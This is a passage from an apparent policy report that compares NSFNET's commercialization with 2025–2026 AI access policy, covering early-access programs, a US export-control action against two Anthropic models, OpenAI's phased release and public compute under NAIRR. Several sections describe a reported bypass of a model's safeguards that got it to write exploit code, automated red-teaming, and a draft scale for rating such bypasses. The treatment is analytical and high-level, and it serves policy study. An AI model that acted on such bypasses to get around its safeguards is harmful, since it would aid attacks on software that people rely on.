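After the hearing, Congress asked the NSF's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, to examine how the NSF had managed the network. The *Review of NSFNET*, dated March 1993, criticized how the NSF had made the decision to commercialize, but not the decision itself. According to Kesan and Shah, who quote it at length, the NSF had kept so few records of its reasons that investigators had to reconstruct them through interviews two years later. The investigators found no sign that supervisors, outside experts or the National Science Board, which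 oversees the agency, had reviewed the permission. They wrote that this "reduces our confidence" in the decision and that the NSF should have announced it to the networking community.

The reviewers nevertheless found no evidence that the NSF should have kept the network closed to business. More connections would benefit researchers and teachers too, so commercialization fitted the agency's mandate. The NSF accepted the review's conclusions and recommendations.

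The review therefore supports Kapor's complaint about the process, but not Schrader's view that the arrangement should have been illegal. Kesan and Shah go further and argue that federal law on rulemaking called for public comment before the NSF acted, though this is their legal argument, not a court's ruling. A NASA networking official gave a less sinister explanation in 1992, writing that the NSF's staff were competent but "hopelessly overburdened".

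### Conditions without records

In December 1993, Cook made a freedom-of-information request to find out whether ANS had complied with the September 1990 letter. The NSF replied in January that it had no data on how ANS calculated the cost of a connection and no documents from ANS showing that commercial users paid their full share. The agency referred him to ANS for a list of the payments and how ANS had spent them, though it was also trying to get a document from Merit.

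The NSF did check quality of service by measuring how long a signal took to cross the network and return, and how fast files moved between computers attached to the backbone. It could use these measurements to tell whether commercial traffic was slowing researchers down, but not whether a bank had paid its share or ANS had spent the money on the network. The NSF therefore could not verify the condition meant to prevent a hidden subsidy. Cook was a persistent critic of the agency, but he was quoting its own replies. The missing records do not prove that ANS broke the conditions.

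Kesan and Shah credit the Inspector General with changing the NSF's behavior, and say the agency's later decisions caused much less controversy. Cook's reporting suggests that the change was incomplete. The NSF was then choosing a company to run the vBNS, a new, faster backbone for research. According to Cook's newsletter, the COOK Report, several prospective bidders asked in May 1993 whether the operator could also use the network commercially, and the NSF did not answer. A bidder who expected to resell spare capacity could offer a lower price than one who assumed this was forbidden, so the NSF's silence could have affected who won.

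That December, Wolff wrote that the operator could share the new backbone. In August 1994, six months after MCI won the contract, he announced a significant reversal of the policy, according to *section of COOK Report Sept-Oct Double Issue Published announcement*, which Farber (1994) forwarded to his mailing list.

### How a partial opening favors the gatekeeper

The case of ANS shows a general problem with opening a system in steps. No seller profits from a ban that applies to everyone, and sellers have to compete once it is lifted. Between those two stages, a company with an exception can sell something that its competitors may not. If the same company also controls the gateway, it has a reason to prolong this period, and ANS did so by refusing CIX's terms. Customers who join during the temporary monopoly may stay after it ends.

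The value of such a monopoly depends on whether customers can get the same thing elsewhere. A publisher who wanted to sell to professors had to reach the regional networks, and there was no other group of professors to sell to. But ANS controlled only part of the path. Few regional networks signed its contract for commercial traffic, so the database seller Dialog could reach few users on ANS's commercial service.

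ANS did not come to dominate the market. PSI was already a sizable competitor by March 1992, and ANS sold its network business to AOL, the online service, for $35 million in 1995. Nobody appears to have counted the customers that competitors lost because of the exclusive right. There is strong evidence that ANS had an unfair advantage, but only weak evidence that this did lasting damage.

### Early access to AI models

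An AI developer controls access to its model more completely than ANS controlled access to its network, because the developer owns the model and decides who may send requests to it. Until the model's general release, a partner with early access can build products that its competitors cannot.

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft is the closest parallel to ANS. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received an exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020. Other companies could send requests to the model through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft could work with the model itself. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, built on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until 14 March. Microsoft's competitors in search therefore waited five weeks to learn which model Bing used. A few other companies, such as the language-teaching service Duolingo,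 also had early access to GPT-4, so Microsoft shared this advantage with a small group. Bing's share of the search market changed little afterwards, which suggests that a short head start may be less valuable than the excitement about it implies.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. They warned that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that nobody else could get. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

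The eleven launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included four companies that had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Amazon and Google had put in billions of dollars, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion between them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

This overlap does not prove favoritism. Anthropic wanted partners whose software many people depend on, and a list based on that alone would include the same four companies. Apple and the Linux Foundation were also launch partners. Some other choices are harder to explain. The list included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but not most of their competitors, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. Anthropic published the program's general purpose and later required new members to meet its security standards.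 These requirements show who could qualify, but not why one qualified company got in before another. Testing for favoritism would require knowing which organizations Anthropic had considered and turned down.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was more open at its lower levels, where people needed no business relationship with the company, but OpenAI still selected the organizations that got its most permissive models.

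A developer can also favor its own products, much as ANS favored its subsidiary. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf made a programming tool, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Anthropic sold a competing tool, Claude Code. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that the company had to save scarce computing power for lasting customers. Windsurf regained full access in July, after a different company bought it. In the meantime, its customers could use other models, but many wanted Claude.

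Researchers complain more about a lack of independence than about prices. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' special programs for researchers are a poor substitute for independent access because they represent too few communities, have too little funding and remain subject to the company's interests. A researcher who depends on a company's invitation may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith, and that independent reviewers help decide who qualifies.

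These cases show who got access first, but not how much early access was worth. A partner's sales may rise because of the model, the partner's existing customers or its marketing, and companies seldom publish figures that would separate these causes. Competing models also shorten any advantage. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a security company excluded from Project Glasswing could use a model similar to Mythos Preview, though with OpenAI's safeguards.

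### Whether safety requires a small group

AI developers have a security reason to keep access exclusive, which the NSF lacked. The traffic ANS carried was harmless, so a second company selling the same service would have endangered nobody. If a model can break into computers, each additional organization given access to it is another place where an attacker might steal a password or bribe an employee.

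The risk grows quickly with the number of members. If each member has an independent 1 percent chance of letting an attacker in during the trial, the chance of at least one failure is about 39 percent with 50 members (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is illustrative, but at any similar figure a developer has good reason to start small and ask for strong security. Large companies often have the best security teams, and one repair to a widely used browser can protect more people than hundreds of repairs to obscure programs.

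This argument justifies limiting the size of the group but not choosing its members in private, since an equally secure hospital network or university laboratory could replace a cloud company without making the group larger. Even a short list of organizations can give many people access, because a large company may let hundreds of employees use the model.

Publishing the criteria would reduce safety only slightly. A developer might reasonably keep some members' names secret, because attackers would target them, but it can still say what it looks for, how it ranks applicants and when it will next admit more. It can also ask someone with no stake in the company to review its choices, whereas nobody independent reviewed the NSF's choices in 1990.

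The safety argument also justifies only some of what members do with their access. When Google uses a model to repair Chrome, the public benefits and competing browser makers lose little. A security vendor that uses the same model to improve a product it sells gains an advantage over competitors who are still waiting. Schrader wanted Congress to make ANS choose between working for the NSF and selling service on the open market. A developer could similarly let early members repair their own systems but not sell products built with the model until competitors can also get it. This rule would be hard to apply to a security company, because protecting customers is both the purpose of the trial and the service the company sells.

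## The US government's limits on new models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice limited who could use new AI models. It barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which led the company to withdraw them from everyone. It also asked OpenAI to offer its next model to only a small group of customers at first. Both limits ended within three weeks, but the review process that followed is still largely secret.

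### The executive order of 2 June

The government was already testing models before their release, with the developers' consent. In May, the federal standards agency NIST (2026) described testing agreements between developers and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

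On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

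The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". A developer can give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who also get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, although news reports usually count them back from public release. The public would therefore wait 43 days if the government took all 30 and the partners then had the model to themselves for 13, as they did with OpenAI's model in June.

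Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits this restriction to the White House adviser David Sacks, who feared that the biggest companies would use a licensing system to their own advantage. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to impose a license requirement.

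### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's employees. NSFNET's operators had been able to label whole networks, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

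The official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Nobody else is known to have stated a condition for lifting the restrictions.

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg did on 16 June. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

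On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the government had allowed the version with fewer safeguards back first, which is consistent with trusted access.

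Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. In a social media post reported by GovConWire, Lutnick said the decision came from work with Anthropic and others in government. Mythos 5 did not return to everyone who had used it before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners.

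Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the bypass that had alarmed officials. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company presented these as its own commitments, some of which continued earlier work. It is not public whether Lutnick required any of them in exchange for lifting the controls.

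The timing also roughly fits the official's condition, because the executive order had given agencies until 2 July to prioritize the defense of their own systems. But at the illustrative rate of 20 percent a month, defenders would have fixed only about 13 percent of the flaws in 19 days (1 − 0.8^(19/30)). Anthropic attributes the return to better safeguards on the model, not to safer government computers.

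### The evidence of danger

Officials had a serious security argument. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public version had the same underlying abilities, so only its safeguards kept attackers from using them. Within three days of release, someone had reported a way around those safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service found a better one, the government could not undo the resulting thefts or sabotage, and officials who waited for proof of harm might act only after it had happened.

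In the reported bypass, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the directive, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company described the flaws as minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June.

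Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others agreed with it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer and now an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw "any factual basis" for the government's action. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new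 safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong".

These findings do not completely rule out the officials' fear, because they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same trick might have worked on harder targets that weaker models could not handle. The official who spoke to Axios referred to a jailbreak of Mythos, which would have been far more serious if it gave the public access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic denied that the technique exposed any such abilities, and the government published nothing to contradict it. Unless officials had secret evidence of something worse, the critics were right about Fable 5.

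The directive's license requirement also did not match the danger. It applied only to foreigners, but a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards works just as well for a criminal in the United States. The requirement stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

The fix also suited the problem poorly. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found able to identify the same flaws. The classifier may make more serious bypasses harder to find, but it did little or nothing to reduce people's ability to identify those flaws.

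### How bad a bypass has to be

Much of the disagreement was about how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards must be before a government withdraws the model. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over one such weakness would stop nearly all new releases. Still, it wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

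With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for bypasses. The draft scores four things:

- how much ability the bypass adds beyond what existing tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on breadth and, if Anthropic's comparisons are right, close to zero on added ability. It might score higher on ease, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A published method that reliably made the model plan whole attacks on power grids would score high on every criterion.

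A scale like this could let both sides state in advance a condition for lifting restrictions, such as reducing a bypass below a certain score. But its first measure depends on how much a bypass adds beyond existing tools. If a careless rival releases a model with dangerous abilities, the same bypass adds less and gets a lower score, even though the public is in more danger. Governments would also use the scale to judge the same companies that are drafting it.

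### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly.

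The letter cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor basis for a worldwide rule, because it gives no reason for a Canadian law firm or a French hospital to need a license.

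A more basic question is whether using a model is an export at all. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a French engineer working in Boston on a visa who asks Fable 5 to correct a program receives only the corrected program, not the model's weights. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

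The government's best reply is that people can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, as Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of doing with Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model.

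Commerce might still have won the lawsuit, because the provision on emerging technology is broad and courts often defer to the government on national security. It lifted the controls seven days after Legion LegalTech sued, which left a judge little time to rule.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick about the company's next release. Two days later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, but limited access to a group of partners. The Associated Press put the number at roughly 20, and OpenAI had not named any of them.

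OpenAI did not rate Sol at its highest level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. The company had spent weeks trying to break the model's safeguards, partly with automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. It conceded that tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

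The government's part in choosing the customers is unclear. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and "shared" the customers' participation with officials. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the customers, which is a much larger role than being told who they were.

OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It hoped that a short delay would lead to a wider release within weeks and to a repeatable process for later models. The company earns more from a wide release, but the limits also harmed defenders, because any security team outside the 20 had to keep using older models.

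The case for a limited release is stronger when a model has fewer safeguards. Mike Britton, an executive at the security company Abnormal AI, called the rollout of Mythos 5 to vetted American organizations "the right model" in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. His view is compatible with Stamos's, since Stamos objected to the withdrawal of the safeguarded version.

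OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the broad release after an evaluation by federal agencies. Officially the government had only made a request, but OpenAI had good reason to treat it as an order because it had just seen what happened to a competitor that declined to pause.

### The review process by December 2026

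According to The Next Web, the White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary review framework on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

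The public therefore does not know which models the framework covers or how officials choose the trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would strengthen the largest companies. The order lets a small developer ask the government whether its model is covered, but a company that has read the rules can plan its tests and release date around them months earlier. ANS had a similar advantage over its competitors on NSFNET. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

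Some open models may be exempt from review altogether. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported an exemption for cheaper ones. This is sensible if those models are well below the danger threshold, but a low-cost model can still be harmful. Review before release matters most for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

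On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a separate pledge at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The pledge is not legally binding, but on 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that they must hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

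As of early December, a developer can volunteer for a review under unpublished rules, and six companies have promised audits that have not begun. The June order does not prevent the Commerce Department from sending another letter to an uncooperative developer.

### Four questions about the lifting

People outside a government can judge a decision to lift a restriction by asking whether officials published the reason, stated in advance the condition for lifting it, let outsiders comment, and had someone review the decision. The table applies these questions to both cases from 2026 and to NSFNET.

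| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | NSFNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the reason published? | Partly, and mostly by Anthropic | Only in general terms, mostly by OpenAI | Yes for the use policy; not for the 1990 permission to ANS |
| Was the lifting condition stated in advance? | Only by an unnamed official | No | Yes from October 1992, in a statute |
| Could outsiders comment? | Through the press, not formally | Through the press, not formally | Not in 1990; yes at the 1992 hearing |
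| Was the decision reviewed? | CAISI tested the safeguards; a customer sued | Agencies tested the model, but no independent review is public | Yes, by the Inspector General in 1993 |

The NSF's record was at first no better than the Commerce Department's. Neither agency chose to publish its letter. The NSF's letter of September 1990 stayed private for fifteen months, while Lutnick's was in the press after four days. The NSF's record improved because Congress held a hearing, wrote a test into law and asked for an investigation, and because the agency later consulted the public about the backbone's replacement. But the Inspector General reported two and a half years after the decision, too late to affect ANS's first contracts.

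CAISI's tests were faster and more technical, but not an independent review. The center belongs to the department that imposed the restriction, and the public knows its verdict on the safeguards only from Anthropic. The tests also covered only whether the safeguards worked, not whether the directive had been justified.

Officials could fairly object that they had days to decide about a possible weapon, while the NSF had years to decide about harmless traffic. They could not reasonably have asked for public comment on 12 June, and publishing the bypass would have helped attackers. This excuses a good deal of secrecy when a government imposes an emergency restriction, but much less when it lifts one, because by then officials have had time to write down their reasons.

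The Commerce Department could have announced in June that Fable 5 would return once CAISI confirmed that new safeguards blocked the reported technique. Anthropic would then have known what to build, and other developers what to test before their releases. Just Security urged the department to publish that kind of guidance, covering the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness.

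The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the NSA could still describe in public what a model must be able to do to meet the framework's threshold for a covered frontier model. OpenAI does this for its "Critical" level without publishing all the tests it uses.

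## Access to computing power

Computing power is more like the NSFNET backbone than an AI model is, because capacity that one user takes is unavailable to others. Operators must therefore ration a limited supply even when every use is harmless, and public money may pay for some of that supply. A shortage ends only when supply grows or prices reduce demand, although a political decision can change whom it affects.

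### How long an upgrade lasts

In 1990 traffic on the backbone was growing by 15 to 20 percent a month. At 15 percent, it would double in about five months (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). The upgrade from 1.544 to 45 Mbit/s multiplied capacity by about 29, but growth at that rate would use up the new capacity in two years (1.15^24 ≈ 29). At 20 percent, it would last about a year and a half.

This calculation assumes that the old lines were full when the new ones opened. Kahin reported that capacity was still ahead of demand. If the old lines had been half full, the upgrade would have lasted about five months longer. Growth was also slower than 15 percent a month. Wolff told Congress in March 1992 that traffic had grown more than fiftyfold since August 1988, which is about 9.5 percent a month. At that rate, a 29-fold upgrade would last about three years.

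The NSF could relieve congestion with new lines because capacity was quickly getting cheaper. By Schrader's figures, it paid two and a half times as much a year for 29 times the capacity.

Demand for AI compute has grown at a similar pace. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that continues, a public cluster just large enough to train such a model today could supply only about 1/28 of the computing needed to train one in two years (2^(24/5) ≈ 28). Chips are not getting cheaper nearly that fast, so a public funder trying to keep up would have to spend much more each year. Better training methods let researchers reach a given level of ability with less computing, but companies benefit from them too.

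### Why a free backbone discouraged private investment

Private carriers had to charge for their lines, while the NSF's backbone was free to the networks it admitted. If a carrier needed $100,000 a year from a regional network to cover its costs, its service would have to be worth at least that much more per year than the backbone's, so a slightly faster or more reliable line would not win the customer. Investors therefore had little reason to build a network for research traffic.

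Free service also gave users no reason to economize. Kahin called the result "undisciplined use" and noted that the academic network BITNET and some federal agencies sent their internal traffic over the backbone. In *Pricing the Internet*, a paper based on later meetings at Harvard, Perlman (1995) observed that the "free" resource had helped the network grow quickly and that the NSF used its acceptable-use policy to manage demand.

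Charging the regional networks, the obvious remedy, would have forced them to raise their members' fees dramatically. Charging by use was also difficult. Kahin noted that counting packets would be expensive and that a packet did not identify the individual who sent it. ANS proposed a partial solution for commercial traffic but never put it into practice. According to Perlman, ANS would have given commercial users separate network addresses, counted the bits they sent ("combits"), and charged them a multiple of the research rate.

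### Three places to move the subsidy

Wolff's idea of subsidizing the backbone's users instead of the backbone did not settle who should receive the money. Kahin described three possible recipients. In theory, the closer the recipient was to the individual user, the harder suppliers would have to work to please that user.

The first option was to add money for networking to researchers' grants, which would need no new application process. But universities paid a fixed price for their connections, so a researcher's extra money would not buy an identifiable service and might end up in general overhead. The NSF could issue vouchers instead of cash, though it would then have to decide whether people could sell them. The option would also favor scientists who already had federal grants over their colleagues in other fields, and research over teaching.

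Universities and colleges were the second possible recipients. The NSF could pay each of them by a formula, perhaps based on its number of science degrees, its location and its financial need. The agency would then not have to choose among competing networks. However, the payments would create an entitlement, which was rare at the NSF, and officials would have to decide whether recipients could spend the money on items such as modems or a database subscription.

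Paying the regional networks was the smallest change, since there were only about two dozen and most already received NSF money. But they competed with one another in some areas, so a large grant to one would hurt the others. The NSF also had no clear reason to refuse the same money to PSI and Alternet, which were privately funded. Kahin suggested tying the subsidy to a network's circuit miles per member, so that it would go mainly to networks serving remote places. Companies could apply too, but few would qualify because they were building in big cities.

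By making the backbone free, the NSF avoided all these choices. It treated every regional network alike and had to manage only one facility, instead of accounts for up to several hundred thousand researchers.

### The National AI Research Resource

The NSF faces the same choices about public money for computing power with its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, after a task force requested by Congress drew up a plan. It combines time on federally funded computers with donations from companies. GovExec reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but that the NSF is now making it permanent.

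#### Who qualifies and for what

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a guide for applicants by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), gives the main rules. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organization based in the United States, though most of the machines are open to noncitizens. Universities and nonprofits of any size qualify, and commercial organizations "may be eligible". NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifically includes startups and small businesses with federal grants.

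A research project must involve AI, use its allocation within 12 months and make its results openly available. These terms resemble the first clause of the NSFNET policy but are easier to enforce, because the NAIRR has only hundreds of projects and can examine each one in advance. Research proposals must be under three pages. At least two reviewers read each one, and applicants hear the result within three months. People who only want to test a machine can apply for a smaller allocation and get an answer in two weeks.

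After the review, a committee matches successful projects to machines. Every organization that provides resources, including the companies, has a representative on the committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the other providers. This could matter to a researcher whose work might embarrass or compete with one of those companies.

#### Demand and supply

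*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. The NSF did not necessarily refuse the other requests, since some were probably still under review. But approval rates understate a shortage, because the committee can give a project less than it asked for or move it to a different machine.

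The pilot served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. A year later the total was about 900, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The pilot therefore added about 500 users in that year, up from an average of about 270 a year over the first 18 months.

Early in the pilot, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's computing power equaled roughly 5,000 H100s, then among Nvidia's best AI chips. Projects could use about 3.3 million hours of it in total, some counted per chip and others per node, a computer that may contain several chips. CSET thought this was probably enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. An equal split among 350 projects would give each about 9,400 hours, slightly more than running one chip or node for a year.

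That is useful to someone with almost no computing power. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

#### Donated credits and public machines

Companies supply much of the NAIRR in kind, as IBM and MCI did for NSFNET. NSF lists $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in support from Nvidia, $24 million of it in computing time. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to Claude through its API. In March 2025, 266 projects used agencies' resources and 172 used companies' resources, with some using both.

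Credits let researchers use new equipment without waiting for a university to build a data center, but the donor decides how long they last. In January 2026, a guide by Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services as "on pause". A company may pause because it has given out everything it promised, but new applicants still cannot use the service. Federally funded machines are more dependable because no company can withdraw them, but they become outdated and the government must pay to replace them. The five newest such systems in the guide had 1,360 chips of the H100 generation.

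The new operations center cannot add to this supply, because the NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out using the center's award to buy or run the computers that researchers use. The center will receive $35 million over five years under a cooperative agreement, the same type of award that Merit had for the backbone. It will build a single web portal, train users and coordinate the providers, and the NSF will review its performance after 24 months. More supply would relieve the shortage of public compute, but it depends on a political decision to pay for machines or on further gifts from companies.

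#### The 1990 options today

The NAIRR combines several of the workshop's options. Its cloud credits are vouchers for researchers, which work better for computing than they would have for networking. Cloud companies bill by the hour and model developers by the token, a short piece of text, so a credit buys an identifiable service. But the pilot does not pay for the research and expects applicants to have other funding. This repeats the division between funded and unfunded researchers that Kahin warned about, which may be getting worse. Allen and Taufer report that the number of new NSF grants fell by about 20 percent in fiscal 2025.

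Supporting institutions or regions would spread the money differently. In states that have historically received little federal research money, the median top-tier research university spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. Some states are building their own supercomputers. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes one in Utah, a $50 million machine with 264 advanced Nvidia chips for researchers, teachers and innovators. The state, its main university, a family foundation and two companies are paying for it. The NSF also has a program for state and regional hubs, which could help places without such partners.

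| Recipient considered in 1990 | Counterpart in AI compute | Main drawback now |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Cloud and model credits | Applicants need other funding for their research |
| Institutions | University clusters | Richer universities can build and staff more |
| Regional networks | State supercomputers and regional hubs | States without wealthy partners may fall behind |
| None (free backbone) | Shared federal machines | Capacity is small, so researchers must compete for it |

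The strongest objection to the free NSFNET backbone, that it crowded out private investment, hardly applies to the NAIRR. NSFNET carried the traffic of most of the customers a private research network could have hoped to attract, whereas the NAIRR is tiny compared with the commercial market for compute. Cloud companies still invest heavily, and the credits they donate may even bring them future customers.

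Making computers free to use does not guarantee equal access, however. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the time on the NSF's national computers. Those figures mostly predate the NAIRR, but they suggest that even when computing time is free, people with the staff and experience to apply for it have an advantage.

The NSF also intends to do more for business. Its description of the next phase promises "practical pathways" for startups and small businesses, which NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* already lists among those the program is meant to serve. The NSF has not said what commercial users would pay or whether they would have to publish their results. The cost rule in the September 1990 letter to ANS is one possible model, though the NSF would need to keep better records of the payments.

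### Export controls on chips

#### The diffusion rule

The US government restricts access to computing power abroad by requiring licenses to export advanced chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended this system to most of the world through the AI diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely unable to buy them. The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports.

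Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The law firm Pillsbury says this left companies to judge the risks themselves. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether the press release itself counted as a rule, which the department would have had to submit to Congress.

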